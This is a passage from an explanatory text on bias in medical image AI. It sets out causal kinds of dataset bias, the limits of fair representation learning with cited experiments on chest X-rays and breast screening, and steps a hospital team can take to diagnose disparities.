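P(Y | X_Z, X_A) = P(Y | X_Z).

One more arrow from A can break this condition in three ways. The chest X-ray examples for prevalence and presentation come from a later paper, *Rethinking Fair Representation Learning for Performance-Sensitive Tasks* (Jones, De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues, 2024).

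- **Prevalence disparity (A → Z):** the condition is more common in one group, so P(Z | A) differs. For example, a larger share of the men in the data than of the women have the disease.
- **Presentation disparity (A → X_Z):** the same condition looks different, so P(X_Z | Z, A) differs. For example, doctors diagnose one group later, when the disease looks more severe on an X-ray.
- **Annotation disparity (A → Y):** the same condition gets different labels, so P(Y | Z, A) differs. For example, software extracts diagnoses from radiologists' reports and makes more mistakes in Spanish than in English.

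### Where the match with the earlier biases fails

Annotation disparity has the same arrow as label bias, and presentation disparity resembles measurement bias. Prevalence disparity resembles historical bias if past injustice made one group sicker, or selection bias if ill members of one group are less likely to get a scan. But the earlier names assume that something has gone wrong, and Jones and colleagues pair each unfair case with a legitimate one:

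| | Difference a model should respect | Difference to correct |
|---|---|---|
| Prevalence | Alzheimer's disease is more common in older people | Some ethnic groups have less access to skin clinics, which distorts the share of cancers in the data |
| Presentation | Breast cancer looks different in men and women because their breast density differs | Clinics in different places refer patients for ultrasound at different stages of a disease |
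| Annotation | Doctors take age into account when diagnosing osteoporosis | Software labels reports more accurately in one language |

The two cases in each row can produce the same data. Jones and colleagues suggest asking whether the difference would remain in an unbiased setting where the hospital might use the model. If not, the difference is probably unfair.

A model may need to reflect a difference between groups even when its cause is unjust. If pollution has given people in a poor district more lung disease, a hospital that predicted their health in an unpolluted world would miss patients who are ill. In lending, by contrast, correcting for historical bias gives people loans they would otherwise not get. Presentation disparity also differs from measurement bias, because there may be no truer image to recover. A scan of dense breast tissue, for example, can already be accurate.

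### How easily a network can read the group

In *The Role of Subgroup Separability in Group-Fair Medical Image Classification*, Jones, Roschewitz and Glocker (2023) trained networks to predict each patient's group from five sets of images. The table gives the AUC, the chance that a network ranks a random member of one group above a random member of the other. Random guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

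| Images | Sex | Age (under 60 or not) | Race or skin type |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retina, PAPILA (420) | 0.642 | 0.812 | |
| Skin, HAM10000 (9,958) | 0.723 | 0.803 | |
| Skin, Fitzpatrick17k (16,012) | | | 0.891 |
| Chest X-ray, CheXpert (127,118) | 0.980 | 0.920 | 0.936 |
| Chest X-ray, MIMIC (183,207) | 0.986 | 0.930 | 0.951 |

Readability affects what label bias does to a model, because the model learns an average over the groups to which the patient might belong:

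P(Y | X) = Σ P(Y | X, A=a) × P(A=a | X).

If a network can detect the group, it therefore learns the mislabelled group's lower recorded rate. Otherwise, it gives both groups the same averaged score, like the lender's model without A. That score may stay above the cut-off if the label bias is moderate.

The researchers tested this by relabelling a quarter of the ill patients in one group as healthy. They found no significant loss of accuracy for any attribute with an AUC below 0.9. As the AUC rose, the mislabelled group lost more accuracy, while the other group was mostly unaffected.

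Low readability does not always protect against label bias, though. Severe bias can push the shared score below the cut-off, so the network misses patients in both groups. A fairness metric that compares the groups would not reveal the problem.

### Training a network to discard the group

A network first turns an image into a list of numbers, called a representation, and then turns the representation into a diagnosis. Fair representation learning is meant to remove group membership from the representation and keep everything else. Adversarial training for this purpose works like adversarial debiasing, except that the second model is trained to identify the group from the representation instead of the predictions. If the representation is independent of A, the predictions are too, which satisfies statistical parity.

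Whether discarding information about the group helps depends on where the hospital will use the model. Suppose that a shadow appears on the X-rays of 80% of ill people and 20% of healthy people, and that 40% of the men and 10% of the women in the training data are ill. An ordinary network that can detect a patient's sex estimates a 73% chance of disease for a man with a shadow and 31% for a woman with one. A network that uses only the shadow estimates 57% for both. With a cut-off of 50%, the ordinary network diagnoses no women.

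| Share of women who are ill where the model is used | Ordinary network right about women | Shadow-only network right about women |
|---|---|---|
| 10%, as in the training data | 90% | 80% |
| 40%, because ill women were missing from the training data | 60% | 80% |

Ignoring sex lowers accuracy in the first setting and raises it in the second. Accuracy is also a poor guide here, because the ordinary network reaches 90% accuracy by missing every ill woman. A hospital that cares more about missed disease than false alarms would choose a lower cut-off.

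### Why it cannot remove something and do no harm

Jones and colleagues prove a general version of this result. They call a fair representation *effective* if it leaves out group information that ordinary training would have included. They call it *harmless* if it contains as much information about the diagnoses in the test data as the whole image does. The proof has three steps:

1. Ordinary training keeps the features that help to predict the recorded diagnosis and drops the rest. If the training data are unbiased, X_A does not help, so there is nothing to remove. An effective method therefore needs biased training data.
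2. A representation without group information cannot use X_A. If the test data are biased, X_A would have helped to predict the diagnosis, so discarding it loses information. A harmless method therefore needs unbiased test data.
3. If the training and test data come from the same distribution, they are either both biased or both unbiased. The method cannot be both effective and harmless.

Most researchers create their test data by splitting one dataset at random, which is the situation in step 3. Jones and colleagues think this explains why earlier comparisons found that bias corrections had no consistent advantage over ordinary training.

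### How far the assumptions hold

The proof assumes that a representation built only from the disease features, X_Z, is independent of the group, A. This assumption fails in the example above, where 44% of the men and 26% of the women have a shadow, so the shadow gives some information about sex.

The conclusion still holds, but for a different reason. If a representation without group information predicted the diagnosis as well as the whole image, the best possible prediction would depend only on that representation and so could not contain group information. Ordinary training that kept only the information needed for that prediction would then leave no group information to remove.

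Full independence therefore reduces accuracy more than ignoring X_A does, because the network must also discard some of the information in the shadow. Parikh, Petersen and colleagues (2026), in *Is invariance all you need for algorithmic fairness?*, cite a lower limit on the resulting error. If a model diagnoses equal shares of both groups, its error rates in the two groups must add up to at least the difference in prevalence, which is 30 percentage points in this example.

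**The assumption that ordinary training keeps only the information needed for the task** is an idealisation that relies on unlimited data. Jones and colleagues accept that a model trained on too little data might keep useless group information, and that removing it could then help. They doubt that this matters for large networks with plenty of data, but it might matter for a hospital with a few hundred images.

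The assumption is also doubtful for hospitals that start from a network someone else has trained. Askari and Golnari (2026), in *Demographic Encoding is Not Exposure*, tested three such networks on CheXpert without retraining them. A simple classifier could predict patients' sex from the networks' representations with an AUC of 0.89 to 1.00.

In practice, the method rarely removes all group information. Askari and Golnari erased the information about sex, race and age that a linear classifier could use, but a nonlinear classifier still recovered sex from one network's representations with an AUC of 0.994.

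Partial removal can still be useful. Before erasure, among patients with disease, the model classified those under 40 as healthy more often than those in the largest age group. Erasure reduced this gap from 16.7 to 5.4 percentage points with one network and from 13.6 to 10.1 with another. The AUC for diagnosis fell by about 0.02 and 0.01, respectively. The proof concerns lost information, not gaps between groups, so these results do not contradict it.

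Parikh and colleagues found that a smaller gap on one measure can come with a larger one on another. They removed half of the women with fluid in the lungs from CheXpert, in both the training and the test data:

| | Ordinary training | Representation made independent of sex | Made independent of sex among patients with the same label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gap in rate of positive predictions | 15 points | 1 | 5 |
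| Equalised odds gap | 10 points | 5 | 2 |
| Gap in how far predicted risk is from the actual rate | 1 point | 10 | 7 |
| AUC for diagnosis | 0.84 | 0.83 | 0.83 |

They argue that removing group information can create new bias. On these X-rays, removing it made the risk scores much less trustworthy for one sex than for the other. Error rates became more equal, although they became less equal on four of the five non-image datasets in the study. The removal was again incomplete, since other classifiers could still predict sex with an AUC of about 0.6.

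### Experiments with three injected biases

Jones and colleagues tested adversarial training on the same five sets of images, with eleven combinations of dataset and attribute. They treated the original data as unbiased and changed half of the ill patients in one group:

- For a presentation disparity, they made the images less sharp.
- For a prevalence disparity, they removed the patients from the data.
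- For an annotation disparity, they relabelled the patients as healthy.

The full study, which included a second version of fair representation learning, took 660 training runs. When both training and test data were unaltered, adversarial training left accuracy about the same or lower for both groups in all eleven combinations.

When the researchers trained on altered data and tested on unaltered data, adversarial training helped the disadvantaged group mainly under presentation disparities, and only where group membership was easy to detect from the images, as in chest X-rays. It helped little under the other two disparities. Where group membership was hard to detect, it made accuracy substantially worse for both groups. Jones and colleagues suggest that faint signs of group membership are harder to separate from signs of disease, so the network loses both.

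These results are almost the opposite of what Jones and colleagues suggested in *No Fair Lunch*. They considered such methods promising for prevalence disparities but doubted that anything except better data could fix presentation disparities in general. Reducing sharpness is a simple, uniform change, so the experiment may be weak evidence about patients whom doctors scan at a later stage of disease.

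The result for annotation is puzzling too. If half of a group's ill patients have the label "healthy", even an unmistakable case has only a 50% chance of a positive label. An ordinary network that can accurately tell which group a patient belongs to should then diagnose almost nobody in that group, and one that ignores the group should do better. Perhaps the adversarial training did not remove enough group information, a problem Parikh and colleagues found with most well-known methods.

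Jones and Glocker (2025), in *A Primer on Causal and Statistical Dataset Biases*, draw on this work to warn that no correction suits every causal graph, and that even a suitable one may fail if the images contain too little information about the group. They still see causal graphs as promising because they make assumptions explicit, so others can challenge them.

*Representation Disentanglement for Fair Chest X-Ray Diagnosis* (Sun, Li and Sun, 2026) reports fairer results with a new method for removing group information, tested on 34,809 CheXpert images across eight groups defined by age, sex and ethnicity.

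In *CIPHER*, Jia, Guo and colleagues (2026) instead generate extra training images, for example by changing a patient's apparent age while keeping the disease. They trained on CheXpert and tested on MIMIC, which comes from another hospital. The method reduced the largest gap in AUC between age groups by 36% and between racial groups by 44%, compared with generating images based on disease alone. Their graph has no separate variables for the true condition and the recorded diagnosis, so it cannot represent an annotation disparity. If the original labels are biased, the generated images may repeat the bias.

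### Clinical results from 2026

Two studies of breast cancer screening compared AI with human readers. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* reports no notable differences between the AI and the first human reader by age, deprivation, ethnicity or breast density. For women of mixed ethnicity, the share of cancers the AI found was 4.8 percentage points lower, but the confidence interval ran from 16 points lower to no difference.

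*Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening* also found no notable differences, in data on 45,602 women. But 25 of its 29 subgroups had fewer than 300 women with cancer. Even with 300, an estimate that the AI finds 80% of cancers has a margin of error of about 4.5 percentage points. Both studies compare the AI with a human reader within each group, so an AI that missed the same cancers as the reader would still pass.

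Other work from 2026 points to causes that such comparisons can miss. *AI performance varies considerably across mammography devices* examined 22,673 mammograms from Siemens, Philips and GE machines. If hospitals serving different groups use different machines, this creates a presentation disparity unrelated to the patients' bodies. *Racial and Ethnic Disparities in the Diagnostic Performance of AI Systems*, a review of American studies, found that ethnic minority patients were less likely to get diagnostic imaging, which can distort the prevalence of disease in the data.

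### What a hospital team needs to find out

Suppose a hospital's chest X-ray model misses disease more often in women than in men. The team should check the labels first, because it needs them to test everything else. *Investigating Label Bias and Representational Sources of Age-Related Disparities in Medical Segmentation* (2025) uses the term "Biased Ruler" for flawed test labels that give a false picture of a model's bias. Radiologists who do not know the patients' sex could re-read a sample of images, and the team could compare the results with later CT scans or biopsies.

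Agreement between radiologists is weaker evidence. *From Detection to Mitigation* (2025) found that radiologists did not disagree disproportionately about any group, and concluded that label errors were probably not a major cause of bias in its chest X-ray model. But radiologists who all overlook the same signs in women would agree with one another. Another starting point, from *Towards Fairness under Label Bias in Image Segmentation*, is to flag labels that contradict a model's confident predictions. The team would still have to know which group has the cleaner labels before it could correct the bias.

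Next, the team should find out which machines took the images and how advanced the disease was when doctors ordered them. Collecting more images may not be enough. In the breast scans examined in *Investigating Label Bias*, models did worse on younger patients, and neither sensitivity to label quality nor an unequal number of difficult cases explained the gap. Younger patients' images seemed to differ in kind, so adding more older patients, for example, would not help.

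The team also has to ask who never got an X-ray, and whether the differences between women and men in its data will hold where it plans to use the model. It cannot find this out from a random split of its own records. *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) found that a network could tell almost perfectly which public dataset an X-ray came from, so a model may rely on features that are absent at the next hospital. The team should also measure how well a network can predict sex from its images, and count the women with each disease in its test data.

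| What the team finds | A reasonable first step |
|---|---|
| Women with the same disease get different labels without a medical reason | Relabel the training and test data to one standard |
| Women's images come from other machines or a later stage of disease | Collect comparable images; try removing group information only if sex is easy to read, and test the result on unaffected data |
| Women with the disease are missing from the data | Find the missing patients, or give more weight to those who are present |
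| The disease really differs between women and men, and will do so in future patients | Keep the difference, and add sex as an input if the image does not reveal it |
| There are too few women with the disease to tell | Collect more cases before choosing a correction |
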